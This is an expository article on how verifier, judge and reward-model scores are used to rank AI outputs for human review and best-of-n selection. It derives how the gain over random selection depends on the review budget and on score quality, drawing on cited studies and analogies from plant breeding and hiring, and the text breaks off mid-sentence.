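# Using verifier and reward-model scores to decide what gets reviewed, and how the gain depends on the budget

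## Scores, rankings and the two kinds of budget

Language models and other AI systems produce answers, proofs and bug reports faster than people can check them. A common response is to give every output a score that should rise with the chance that the output is correct or good. The order of the scores then determines which outputs a person reviews, which ones a model redoes and which ones go straight to the user. The score usually comes from another model, and it is often wrong. How much the ordering helps, compared with spending the same effort on outputs picked at random, depends on the quality of the score and, in ways that are easy to get backwards, on how much effort is available.

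Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, 60 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 100. A reviewer who picks the 100 at random can expect to catch 6 of the wrong answers and miss the other 54. If 36 of the wrong answers are among the 100 with the lowest scores, checking those instead catches six times as many in the same time.

Those numbers are made up, but real ones can look similar. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, solve 1,319 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. It got 80 of them wrong, or 6.1%. With a budget of 66 reviews (5% of the answers), a reviewer using one score would have found 39 of the errors, and a reviewer using another would have found 21. Picking at random would have found about 4.

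### Where the scores come from

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether an answer is correct and returns a verdict or a score. A reward model predicts how good people would find an answer and returns a number. The two overlap in practice, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) uses the terms almost interchangeably. Some verifiers assess only the final answer, while others score each step of the reasoning and combine the step scores.

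Most reward models learn from comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place a small component that outputs a single number, $r$. Training then adjusts the model so that the scores fit the recorded preferences under the Bradley–Terry model:

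$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point higher than B, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A, and if A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine what a score of, say, 4 means on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

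Scores can also come from a judge model, a language model instructed to say whether an answer is correct. Gulati and Wunder take the probability that the judge gives to "yes" at the point where its verdict is due, and divide it by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This needs no labelled data. Their other score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations (the numbers it computes before producing its output) at that same point. The probe did better on Gemma's maths answers, where it found 39 errors and the judge found 21, but fitting it required thousands of answers already marked right or wrong.

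Code can be scored by the share of unit tests it passes. These tests run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. They are more dependable than scores from a model, but Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out that insecure code can pass them, just as flawed reasoning can reach the right answer to a maths problem.

These scores are on quite different scales, but that makes no difference to a reviewer who can check exactly 100 answers. Squaring the judge's probabilities, taking their logarithms, or replacing them with the ranks 1 to 1,000 leaves the same 100 answers at the bottom. The score therefore doesn't need to be calibrated. It can be 0.9 for a group of answers of which far fewer than 90% are correct, and still put them in a useful order. For example, Gemma's yes-probabilities give a usable ranking through small differences, even though all but 49 of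 the 1,319 lie within 0.02 of zero or one and seem useless as measures of confidence.

Ties do hurt, since a score that takes only two values leaves the reviewer to pick at random within each group. Calibration also matters once a rule acts on the value of the score. For example, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, stop a model's generation as soon as one candidate answer scores above a set threshold. A verifier whose scores are all too high would stop generation too early, even if it ranked the answers perfectly.

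### Measuring a ranking

Four standard quantities describe the example. Error prevalence is the share of all answers that are wrong before any review, here 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Recall at budget is the share of all errors that are among the reviewed answers, here 36 of 60, or 60%. Precision at budget is the share of reviewed answers that are wrong, here 36 of 100, or 36%. The residual error rate is the share of unreviewed answers that are wrong, here 24 of 900, or 2.7%. Precision cannot exceed 60% in this example, however good the score is, because the 100 reviewed answers can include at most 60 errors.

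The true positive rate and false positive rate split the same count by what the answers really are. If "positive" means "flagged as a likely error", the true positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags (60%, the same thing as recall) and the false positive rate is the share of correct answers flagged, 64 of 940, or 6.8%. Prevalence ties the two rates to the budget. Writing $b$ for the share of answers reviewed and $\pi$ for the prevalence of errors,

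$$b = \pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR},$$

which in the example is 0.036 + 0.064 = 0.1.

Papers on verifiers often reverse the labels and call an answer positive when the verifier accepts it, as Dorner and colleagues do. The same cut then has a true positive rate of 93% (876 of the 940 correct answers are accepted) and a false positive rate of 40% (24 of the 60 wrong answers are accepted). The ranking is unchanged, but a reader who misses the switch will misread the numbers.

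Each position of the cut, from "flag nothing" to "flag everything", gives a true positive rate and a false positive rate. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the first against the second as the cut moves. A random ordering gives the diagonal, while a perfect ordering gives a curve that goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

AUROC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. It is the same whichever class counts as positive. The example has 60 × 940 = 56,400 such pairs. A value of 0.5 means the score orders the pairs no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer scores above every wrong one. AUROC also measures how much ties weaken a score. For Gemma's maths answers, Gulati and Wunder measured an AUROC of 0.848 with the judge's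 yes-probability and 0.703 with only its yes-or-no verdict.

AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, so it can hide the part that a particular budget uses. Here are two invented rankings of the same 1,000 answers.

| Answers reviewed | Errors found, ranking A | Errors found, ranking B | Errors found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 36 | 20 | 6 |
| 200 | 45 | 45 | 12 |
| 500 | 54 | 59 | 30 |
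| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If the errors are spread evenly between one row and the next, both rankings have an AUROC of 0.85, with B very slightly ahead. Yet a reviewer with time for 100 answers finds 16 more errors with A. This can happen because, as Gulati and Wunder prove, AUROC determines only the average recall over all budgets from 0 to 100% for a given prevalence, so recall at an 80% budget counts as much as recall at 5%. In their data on GSM8K answers from the model Qwen2.5 7B, the judge's AUROC was 0.873 and the probe's was 0.858, a gap too small to distinguish from noise, but at a 5% budget the probe caught 40% of the errors and the judge caught 31%.

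### Two budgets that pull in opposite directions

The reviewer's budget is the budget fraction $b$, the share of a fixed set of items that the reviewer can check. The same scores are also commonly used in best-of-n, where a system samples $n$ answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score. The budget there is $n$, the number of answers sampled.

A bigger budget makes best-of-n more selective but review less selective. With two candidates, best-of-n keeps half of what it samples, and with a hundred it keeps one in a hundred. If there are 1,000 answers to review, raising the budget from 100 reviews to 500 extends review from the most suspicious tenth to the most suspicious half. Best-of-20 is about as selective as reviewing 5% of the answers, and best-of-2 is about as selective as reviewing half.

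So "the gain disappears at large budgets" can describe two quite different troubles. In best-of-n with a very large $n$, the winner comes from the extreme top of the score's range, and everything hangs on whether the answers up there are really correct. If a few kinds of wrong answer get extremely high scores, more sampling makes it more likely that one of them is in the batch, and then it wins. True quality can stall or even fall while the winning score keeps rising, which is what researchers call overoptimization. A reviewer with time for 900 of the 1,000 answers has no such problem. Random picking would already catch about 54 of the 60 errors, and even a perfect ranking could add only 6. A better score would help in the best-of-n case and would hardly matter to the reviewer. (A wrong answer with a very high score is bad news in both settings, all the same. In best-of-n it wins, and in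 review it sits at the back of the queue.)

Best-of-n compares scores only among answers to one question, whereas a review queue also compares them across questions. As the Bradley–Terry formula shows, preference training allows the scores for each prompt to have a different offset. These offsets don't affect best-of-n, but they can reorder a mixed queue. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* using HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot responses with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. They kept the top-scoring 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. Then they subtracted the reward model's average score for other responses to the same prompt from each score, and selected again. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, so best-of-n would have made the same choices. But the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to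 0.33 points.

The opposite mistake is to trust a score in best-of-n because it does well on answers pooled from many questions. A score that measures only how hard the question is can separate right from wrong answers across questions, since hard questions attract more errors. Among answers to a single question it is constant, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a 2026 analysis of reasoning models, notes that its AUROC there is exactly one half. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports results for a certainty score computed from the model's own token predictions. Its AUROC was 0.799 over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, but 0.583 over pairs from the same question. The pooled figure was barely affected by this weakness because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

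### Selection gain and its two baselines

Selection gain is how much the outcome improves compared with using the same budget on randomly chosen items. This definition applies to both kinds of budget, but each has its own outcome and random baseline.

In review, the outcome might be the number of errors caught. Random picking catches a share $b$ of the errors on average, which is 6 in the example. The ranking catches 36, so the gain is 30 errors. In best-of-n, the outcome is whether the chosen answer is correct. Picking at random among $n$ candidates is no better than sampling once, so that baseline does not change with $n$.

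The oracle baseline is the result of a selector that knows the true outcomes. Nobody has such a selector in practice, but the baseline shows the largest possible gain. In the example, an oracle reviewer would catch all 60 errors with 40 reviews left over, a gain of 54, compared with 30 for the ranking. In best-of-n, the oracle succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct, which has probability $1-(1-p)^n$ if each sample is independently correct with probability $p$.

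That formula holds for each question separately, and applying it to an average can mislead. In an experiment in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026), a model wrote five candidate answers to questions about each video. Random choice among the five was right about 43% of the time. Putting 0.43 into the formula gives an oracle of 94%, but the actual oracle was only about 72%, probably because the model gets some questions right nearly every time and others almost never. One verifier's choices were right about 53% of the time, a gain of 10 points out of a possible 29. Stating the gain this way describes the verifier more fairly than "53% accurate" or "10 points better than chance".

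In the HelpSteer experiment, the random baseline is the average rating of the whole pool, 2.83. Selecting by score gave 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, and sorting by the human ratings gave 3.73. The model that lost 0.33 points when prompt averages were removed from its scores lost most of its gain over the baseline. The 3.73 is probably somewhat too high as a ceiling, because only one person rated each response and sorting by the ratings also favors responses with generous raters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski treat it as a bound on the observed ratings only.

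The random baseline matters most when the intervention helps even on randomly chosen problems. Gulati and Wunder also tried recomputation, in which a model solves a problem five more times and takes a majority vote. Doing this for every GSM8K problem raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 82.5% to 89.5%. Recomputing a random tenth of the problems should therefore add about 0.7 points without using any score, and only the gain beyond that should be attributed to the ranking.

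## How the gain changes with the fraction reviewed

Ranking items by score has no gain over random picking when the budget is zero, because nothing is reviewed, or when the budget covers every item, because both methods review everything. Between these extremes, the gain rises and then falls. The budget at which the gain peaks depends on the kind of outcome and on where in the ranking the score is accurate. The formula is simplest when the benefit of a review varies smoothly from item to item.

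### When the benefit varies smoothly

Suppose a software team has 1,000 bug reports, and investigating a report prevents some loss. The losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of $100. The team also has a score for each report, and score and loss are jointly normal with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5. It investigates the share $b$ of reports with the highest scores. (A high score here means "look at this one". With a correctness score, review starts from the lowest values instead.)

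Measure the score in standard deviations from its mean. Under joint normality the expected loss rises in a straight line with the score, so investigating a report with score $s$ should prevent $\rho\sigma s$ more than investigating an average one. At $s=2$ that is $100 more. The team takes every report above a cutoff $z$, which leaves a share $b$ of the bell curve to its right. If $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve, the average score of those reports is

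$$\frac{1}{b}\int_z^\infty s\,\varphi(s)\,ds=\frac{\varphi(z)}{b},$$

because $s\,\varphi(s)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(s)$. Multiplying by $\rho\sigma$ gives the mean gain per reviewed item:

$$\text{gain per reviewed item}=\rho\,\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{b}.$$

The factor $\varphi(z)/b$ is called the selection intensity. It depends only on the budget.

| Share reviewed | Cutoff $z$ | Selection intensity $\varphi(z)/b$ | Gain per report | Total gain over random |
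|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.063 | $103 | $5,200 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.755 | $88 | $8,800 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.400 | $70 | $14,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.798 | $40 | $19,900 |
| 80% | −0.84 | 0.350 | $17 | $14,000 |
| 100% | none | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The gain per report falls all the way down the table, while the total gain rises until the team investigates half the reports and then falls. The claim that "rankings matter most when the budget is small" is therefore true of the gain per review but not of the total. The total is the number of reviews times the gain per review, so the $b$ cancels and the total is proportional to $\varphi(z)$, which is highest at $z=0$. At that point the next report in the queue is average. Every report after it is worse than average, while a random pick would still be average on average, so each further review reduces the ranking's total advantage over random selection.

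Investigating more than half of the reports may well be worthwhile, even though the advantage over random picking shrinks past that point. If investigating the average report prevents a loss of $200, investigating the one at the 80% mark should still prevent about $158.

A perfect score has $\rho=1$, so in this model an imperfect score achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the oracle's gain at every budget. In the HelpSteer experiment, the reward models achieved roughly 40% to 55% of the oracle's gain. If the 0-to-4 ratings were close enough to normally distributed, those fractions would also be the models' correlations with the ratings.

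### Breeders and employers

Plant and animal breeders worked this out long before language models existed. A breeder wants parents with good genes but can observe only traits such as yield. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, trace the usual method to Smith's paper "A discriminant function for plant selection". Smith combined several traits into one number that predicts a plant's overall genetic merit, and assumed that the number and the merit are jointly normal. Hazel and Lush later called this number a "total score", and Hazel called it a "selection index". Pearson had already used the normal distribution to predict breeding values from a single trait.

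*Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the gain from selecting a proportion $p$ of the candidates as $k\,\sigma_H\,\rho_{HI}$, where $k$ is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by $p$. This is the formula above in different notation. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* gives the gain per breeding cycle as $h^2\,i\,\sigma_p$, where $i$ is the selection intensity, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the observed trait and $h^2$ is its heritability. This matches the first formula when a breeder selects on the trait itself. The trait's correlation with the genetic value is then $h$, and the genetic values have a standard deviation of $h\sigma_p$, so the product of the two is $h^2\sigma_p$.

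Breeders care about the gain per selected plant, because only selected plants have offspring, so by the formula they always do better by selecting a smaller share. Reviewers usually care about the total gain, because every error they catch counts.

Hiring is closer to error-finding, because employers often sort people into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Taylor and Russell (1939), writing at the Western Electric Company, argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* against what they saw as unwarranted pessimism about hiring tests. Such tests typically had a correlation $r$ of 0.2 to 0.5 with job performance. On a standard measure of the time, $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, they scored 2% to 13% of a perfect test. That measure reflects how precisely a test predicts one person's performance, but an employer only needs the people hired to be better, as a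 group, than the applicants.

Suppose half of the current staff are satisfactory, test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, and the employer hires the top 30% of applicants. Taylor and Russell calculated that 74% of the new staff would then be satisfactory, compared with 50% without the test. Hiring only the top 10% raises the figure to 84%. The test helps an employer who hires 20% of applicants more than a perfect test helps one who hires 65%. No test helps an employer who has to hire every applicant.

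### When answers are simply right or wrong

Their tables carry over to review almost unchanged. Read "satisfactory" as "wrong answer" and "hired" as "reviewed". The share of satisfactory people among those hired becomes precision at budget, and multiplying it by the budget fraction and dividing by the prevalence gives recall. The table below does this for 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a correlation of 0.5 between the score and an underlying degree of wrongness. (The error counts come from the same calculation before rounding.)

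| Answers reviewed | Precision | Errors found | Errors found at random | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| 100 | 32% | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| 200 | 26% | 51 | 20 | 31 |
| 300 | 22% | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| 400 | 19% | 76 | 40 | 36 |
| 500 | 17% | 84 | 50 | 34 |
| 800 | 12% | 97 | 80 | 17 |

Each review can find at most one error, so recall cannot exceed $b/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the error prevalence, until the budget is large enough to cover every error. Low recall can therefore result from a small budget rather than a bad score. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of the problems in Gulati and Wunder's sample from the MATH benchmark wrong, and reviewing 5% of its answers with the probe found 10.1% of the errors. The maximum possible at that budget was also about 10.1%, so nearly every reviewed answer was wrong.

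In the table, the advantage over random picking peaks at a budget of about 37%. As with the bug reports, reviewing the next answer in the queue finds, on average, a number of errors equal to that answer's probability of being wrong, while one more random review finds $\pi$. If that probability falls steadily along the queue, the advantage grows while the probability is above $\pi$ and shrinks once it is below, so the peak is where the probability equals $\pi$. With a perfect score the peak is at $b=\pi$, here 10%, because every error has been found by then. With a very weak score in this normal model, the peak is close to 50%.

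Ranking A from the earlier table, with 60 errors in 1,000 answers, shows the same pattern without assuming a bell curve. Reviews 101 to 200 yield 9 errors, a rate of 9%, which is above the 6% prevalence. The next 300 reviews yield another 9, a rate of 3%, which is below it. The advantage over random picking therefore falls from 33 errors at 200 reviews to 24 at 500. Whether to continue past 200 depends on the costs of a check and of a missed error, not on the prevalence.

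### Two identities

The users of a system mostly care about the errors that got through. Suppose there are $N$ answers, $W$ of them wrong, and a reviewer checks $M$ and catches $C$ errors. That leaves $W-C$ errors among $N-M$ unreviewed answers. Since $W=\pi N$, $M=bN$ and $C$ is the recall $R$ times $W$,

$$\text{residual error rate}=\frac{W-C}{N-M}=\pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}.$$

In the running example, the residual error rate is 0.06 × 0.4 / 0.9, or 2.7%. Under random review, $R$ equals $b$ on average, so the residual error rate stays at $\pi$ whatever the budget.

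Gulati and Wunder, who prove the identity this way, draw two practical lessons from it. First, recall determines the residual error rate at a given budget and prevalence, so a paper that reports improvements in both is reporting the same result twice. Second, the same improvement in recall lowers the residual error rate more where errors are common. On GSM8K, the probe's recall exceeded the judge's by 22.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and 10.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama made about three times as many errors, so using the probe instead of the judge lowered its residual error rate by 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 for Gemma.

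Their other identity connects recall to AUROC:

$$\text{average recall over all budgets}=\frac{\pi}{2}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{AUROC}.$$

It also follows from counting the budgets that catch each error and adding up those counts. Every budget of at least $r$ reviews catches an error at position $r$ in the review order. That is $N-r+1$ of the $N$ possible budgets, one ending at the error itself and one ending at each later answer.

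- The errors themselves contribute $W$.
- Each pair of errors contributes 1, because one of the two is behind the other. That makes $W(W-1)/2$.
- Each pair of an error and a correct answer contributes 1 if the correct answer is behind the error, which is exactly when the score orders the pair properly. That makes $\text{AUROC}\cdot W(N-W)$.

Dividing the sum by $NW$ gives the right-hand side of the identity plus $1/(2N)$. The extra term appears because reviews are counted in whole numbers, and it is negligible for a thousand answers.

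Rankings A and B had nearly the same AUROC but different recall at small budgets, and the gap in recall can be much wider than theirs. In another example with 1,000 answers and 60 errors, an "alarm" score gives its lowest values to 30 of the errors and orders the other 970 answers at random. A "clearance" score gives its highest values to 470 of the 940 correct answers and orders the other 530 at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, because each score is certain to rank the error below the correct answer in half of all error-correct pairs and does so with probability one half in the rest.

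With a budget of 5%, or 50 reviews, reviewers find about 31 errors using the alarm score and about 6 using the clearance score. Recall is 51% with the alarm score and 9% with the clearance score, while random picking would give 5%. With 530 reviews, they find all 60 errors using the clearance score and about 45 using the alarm score. The two scores perform equally well at around 353 reviews. The largest gain over random picking is 28 errors for both scores, but the alarm score reaches it at 30 reviews and the clearance score at 530.

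### More reviews or a better score

A team with some money left could pay for more reviews or for a better score. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) proposes a way to compare the two for programmes whose participants benefit by different amounts. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) adapts it to a problem with the same structure as review. A public agency wants to find the worst-off share $\pi$ of a population, can screen a share $b$, and screens the people with the worst predicted outcomes. The system's value $V$ is the share of the worst-off that it screens, which is recall at budget.

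The prediction-access ratio compares a small step in each direction:

$$\text{PAR}=\frac{V(b+\Delta_b,\,R^2)-V(b,\,R^2)}{V(b,\,R^2+\Delta_{R^2})-V(b,\,R^2)}.$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. When outcomes and predictions are jointly normal, it is the square of their correlation. If both steps are one percentage point, a ratio of 3 means that screening one more percent of the population finds three times as many additional people as raising $R^2$ by one percentage point. The agency should then buy more screening unless it costs more than three times as much as the better predictions.

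In the joint normal model, recall is

$$V=\frac{1}{\pi}\,\Phi_2\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(b),\,\Phi^{-1}(\pi);\,\sqrt{R^2}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a cutoff on the standard bell curve and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that two standard normal variables with the given correlation both fall below their cutoffs. This is Taylor and Russell's calculation again, arranged to give recall. Its two slopes are

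$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b}=\frac{1}{\pi}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\sqrt{R^2}\,\Phi^{-1}(b)}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial R^2}=\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\varphi_2}{2\sqrt{R^2}},$$

with $\varphi_2$ for the joint density at the two cutoffs. The $\Phi$ term in the slope for $b$ is the probability that the next person in the queue is one of the worst-off, which is the quantity that set the peak earlier.

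Suppose 10% of the 1,000 answers are reviewed, 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, and the correlation is 0.5, so $R^2$ is 25%. Reviewing one more percentage point of the answers adds 2.3 points of recall, while one more point of $R^2$ adds 0.6, a ratio of about 3.7. Larger steps give a similar result. Doubling the reviews raises recall from 32% to 51%. Reaching 51% with the original 100 reviews would require a correlation of about 0.75, or an $R^2$ of 56%. But if a point of review cost four times as much as a point of $R^2$, improving the score would add slightly more recall for the same money.

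Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove three results about the ratio in this model.

For any $R^2$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any $\pi$ up to one half, the ratio grows without limit as the budget $b$ shrinks, at least about as fast as $b^{-1/(1-R^2)}$. With an $R^2$ of 50%, halving a tiny budget roughly quadruples this lower bound. The recall ceiling explains much of this growth. At a budget of 1% and a prevalence of 10%, even a perfect score finds only a tenth of the errors, so a better score has little room to help. However, going from 1% to 2% takes twice as many reviewers, while the ratio is calculated as if this were the same size of step as going from 50% to 51%, so the difference has to be included in the costs.

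The second is that improvements in prediction have the steepest effect in two places, where $R^2$ is close to zero and where $R^2$ is close to 1 with the budget matching the prevalence. In both places, the ratio for very small steps goes to zero, and the paper calls prediction "a first and last-mile effort". The steepness near zero is largely due to measuring prediction by $R^2$, since raising $R^2$ from zero to 1% means raising the correlation from zero to 0.1, which is quite a big step. Measured per point of correlation, the slope at zero is finite and often small. With a budget and a prevalence of 10%, raising the correlation from zero to 0.01 adds 0.3 percentage points of recall, while one more percentage point of random review adds 1 point. The effect near an $R^2$ of 1 is still steep when measured by correlation, but few real scores are that accurate.

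The third result covers the middle ground. For equal and very small steps, the ratio is at least 1 under either of these sets of conditions:

- $R^2$ is between 15% and 85%, the prevalence is between 3% and 50%, and the budget is no larger than the prevalence.
- $R^2$ is between 20% and 50%, the prevalence is at least 15%, and the budget is at most half.

With 6% errors, a 5% budget can meet the first set of conditions, but a 10% budget meets neither set. The ratio may still be above 1 at the 10% budget because the bounds are conservative.

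### The German jobseekers

Real outcomes are rarely normally distributed, so Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also calculated the ratio from German labour market records. The records covered 553,980 spells of unemployment among 274,515 people, all beginning between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long a person would stay unemployed, and tested it on spells from 2015. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment.

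The model explained 15% of the variation in unemployment duration, which is fairly typical for predictions of this kind. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% would have reached 56%. Reaching three quarters would have required screening about 40% of all jobseekers, which is 25 percentage points more than the share who need help. This gap hardly changed under wider or narrower definitions of "worst-off".

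Calculating the ratio required a slightly better model, which did not exist, so the paper simulated one by moving every prediction the same fraction of the way towards the true outcome. Raising $R^2$ from 15% to 25% takes a move of about 6%. The paper compared this improvement with screening another 10% of jobseekers. With the real model, the ratio was high at small capacities and stayed above 1 at larger ones, as the theory suggests. With no predictive power, which makes screening random, the ratio was below 1 when the office could screen at least a tenth of jobseekers. At smaller capacities, adding capacity was often still the better choice.

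Real improvements are less even than this. The same study compared the model with a decision tree four levels deep. The tree's $R^2$ was about 5 points lower, and its recall was 1% to 8% lower depending on the budget. These losses did not follow the pattern that shrinking all the errors evenly would produce, partly because the bigger model was especially good at telling long spells apart. The alarm and clearance scores are an extreme case of this unevenness, since they have the same AUROC but differ by 25 errors at a 5% budget.

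### What the ratio takes for granted

Counting how many of the worst-off are reached treats them all as equally important, and the best way to spend the budget can depend on that assumption. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cash transfer programme with survey data from 4,694 Ethiopian households, a third of them below the poverty line. The programme could give $100 to more households or spend $13 per household on surveys that help to identify the poor. At the best mix of two investments, the ratio of their marginal benefits equals the ratio of their marginal costs, unless one of them is at its limit. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, a programme that surveyed 20% of households and gave transfers to 5% met this condition.

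The researchers then changed the goal to a standard economic measure in which money matters more the poorer a household is. Under that goal, the same programme was no longer efficient. It should have spent more on surveys and less on transfers, and a new programme should have put much of its early money into data. Review is similar when a few errors are disasters and most are typos. Counting errors could then understate the value of a better score that moves the disasters to the front.

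In the same paper, results for German jobseekers show how quickly the benefit of improving a score can shrink. The researchers divided the available information into five groups and added them one at a time. A person's past dealings with the employment agency accounted for most of the improvement, and the other groups added comparatively little. If each group cost as much as screening another 5% of jobseekers (an assumption, since the real costs are unknown), the best plan would be to buy the most useful information early and then spend on screening more people.

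The jobseeker model also assumes that false alarms do no harm. That is reasonable for an employment office, where the worst result is an unnecessary appointment. The assumption is less safe for AI output, because a reviewer can "correct" an answer that was right. When Llama 3.1 8B redid its maths problems by majority vote, 28 correct answers became wrong. As the budget grows, review reaches answers that are increasingly likely to be correct, so this harm makes extra review less valuable than the ratio implies. Reviewers who overlook some errors are less of a problem for the comparison. If they miss the same share of errors throughout the queue, the benefits of more review and of a better score shrink by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

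Finally, the comparison needs a price for each option. For AI review, the two prices are often hard to separate, because a better score may need labels, which come from checking answers. Gulati and Wunder could take the thousands of labels for their probe from an answer key. A team without one would need its reviewers to produce the labels, which would take many batches at 66 checks per batch (the 5% budget for Gemma's maths answers). But every review produces a label that can help train the next score, so part of the money spent on review also goes towards better prediction. Reviewers have to be paid for every batch, while a set of labels is mostly a one-off expense until the model or the task changes and someone has to validate the score again.

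## Choosing one answer from many samples

A best-of-n system gives the model the same question $n$ times, with enough randomness that the answers differ. It then scores each answer and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Each returned answer therefore requires generating and scoring $n$ answers.

### How far up the winner comes from

An answer's percentile is the probability that another random sample from the model, for the same question, would score lower. If ties are negligible, the percentiles of random samples are uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that $n$ independent samples all have percentiles below $u$ is $u^n$, so the percentile of the highest-scoring sample has density $nu^{n-1}$ and mean $n/(n+1)$.

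Without ties, $n/(n+1)$ is also the probability that the winner outscores one fresh sample, because each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to have the top score and $n$ of them belong to best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on this win rate, since ties lower it. If a model has only two answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time, the win rate can't exceed 75% however large $n$ is, counting a tie as half a win.

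A second measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far selection moves the output away from what the model would normally produce. It is the average, over winning answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made that answer. Researchers often plot gains against it, since a small divergence suggests that the model's other abilities have survived. Using the density above,

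$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is also only an upper bound, though many papers give it as an exact result. It is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples. If no answer has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the formula is at most 0.002 too high at $n=10$. In the two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $n$. Word-for-word repeats are rare among long answers but not among short factual ones. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the true value at around 20 samples.

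### When quality follows the score

Percentiles say nothing about whether the winner is any good. For that, suppose again that score and quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and that quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Expected quality then rises in a straight line with the score, so

$$\text{gain over one sample}=\rho\,\sigma\,m_n,\qquad m_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

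where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The last column of the table uses a correlation of 0.5 and a quality scale with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| $n$ | Mean percentile | KL formula | Expected maximum $m_n$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 | 16.2 |

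Going from 10 samples to 100 adds 4.8 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 3.7. Doubling the gain of best-of-10 would take nearly 600 samples. The gain keeps growing with more samples, though, as long as the correlation is positive. In *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) calculate an expected maximum of 4.86 for a million draws and 6.09 for a billion. They also advise against the popular approximation $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which gives 3.53 at $n=500$, where the true value is 3.04.

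These figures are a little lower than the selection intensities for review. The intensity is 1.755 for reviewing the top tenth of a large set but 1.54 for best-of-10, because about 35% of batches of ten contain no answer from the model's top tenth.

The growth stays steady only if the straight line continues to the most extreme scores. A learned score isn't guaranteed to behave this way, and where the line bends down, more samples can make the chosen answer worse.

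### Coverage and selection

When answers are either right or wrong, best-of-n succeeds only if at least one sample is correct and the score ranks a correct sample first. The probability that at least one of the $n$ samples is correct is called coverage, or pass@n. It cannot fall as $n$ grows, and it is the oracle baseline for best-of-n.

Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, separate the two parts with an identity. If candidate $i$ has a true success probability $q_i$, then

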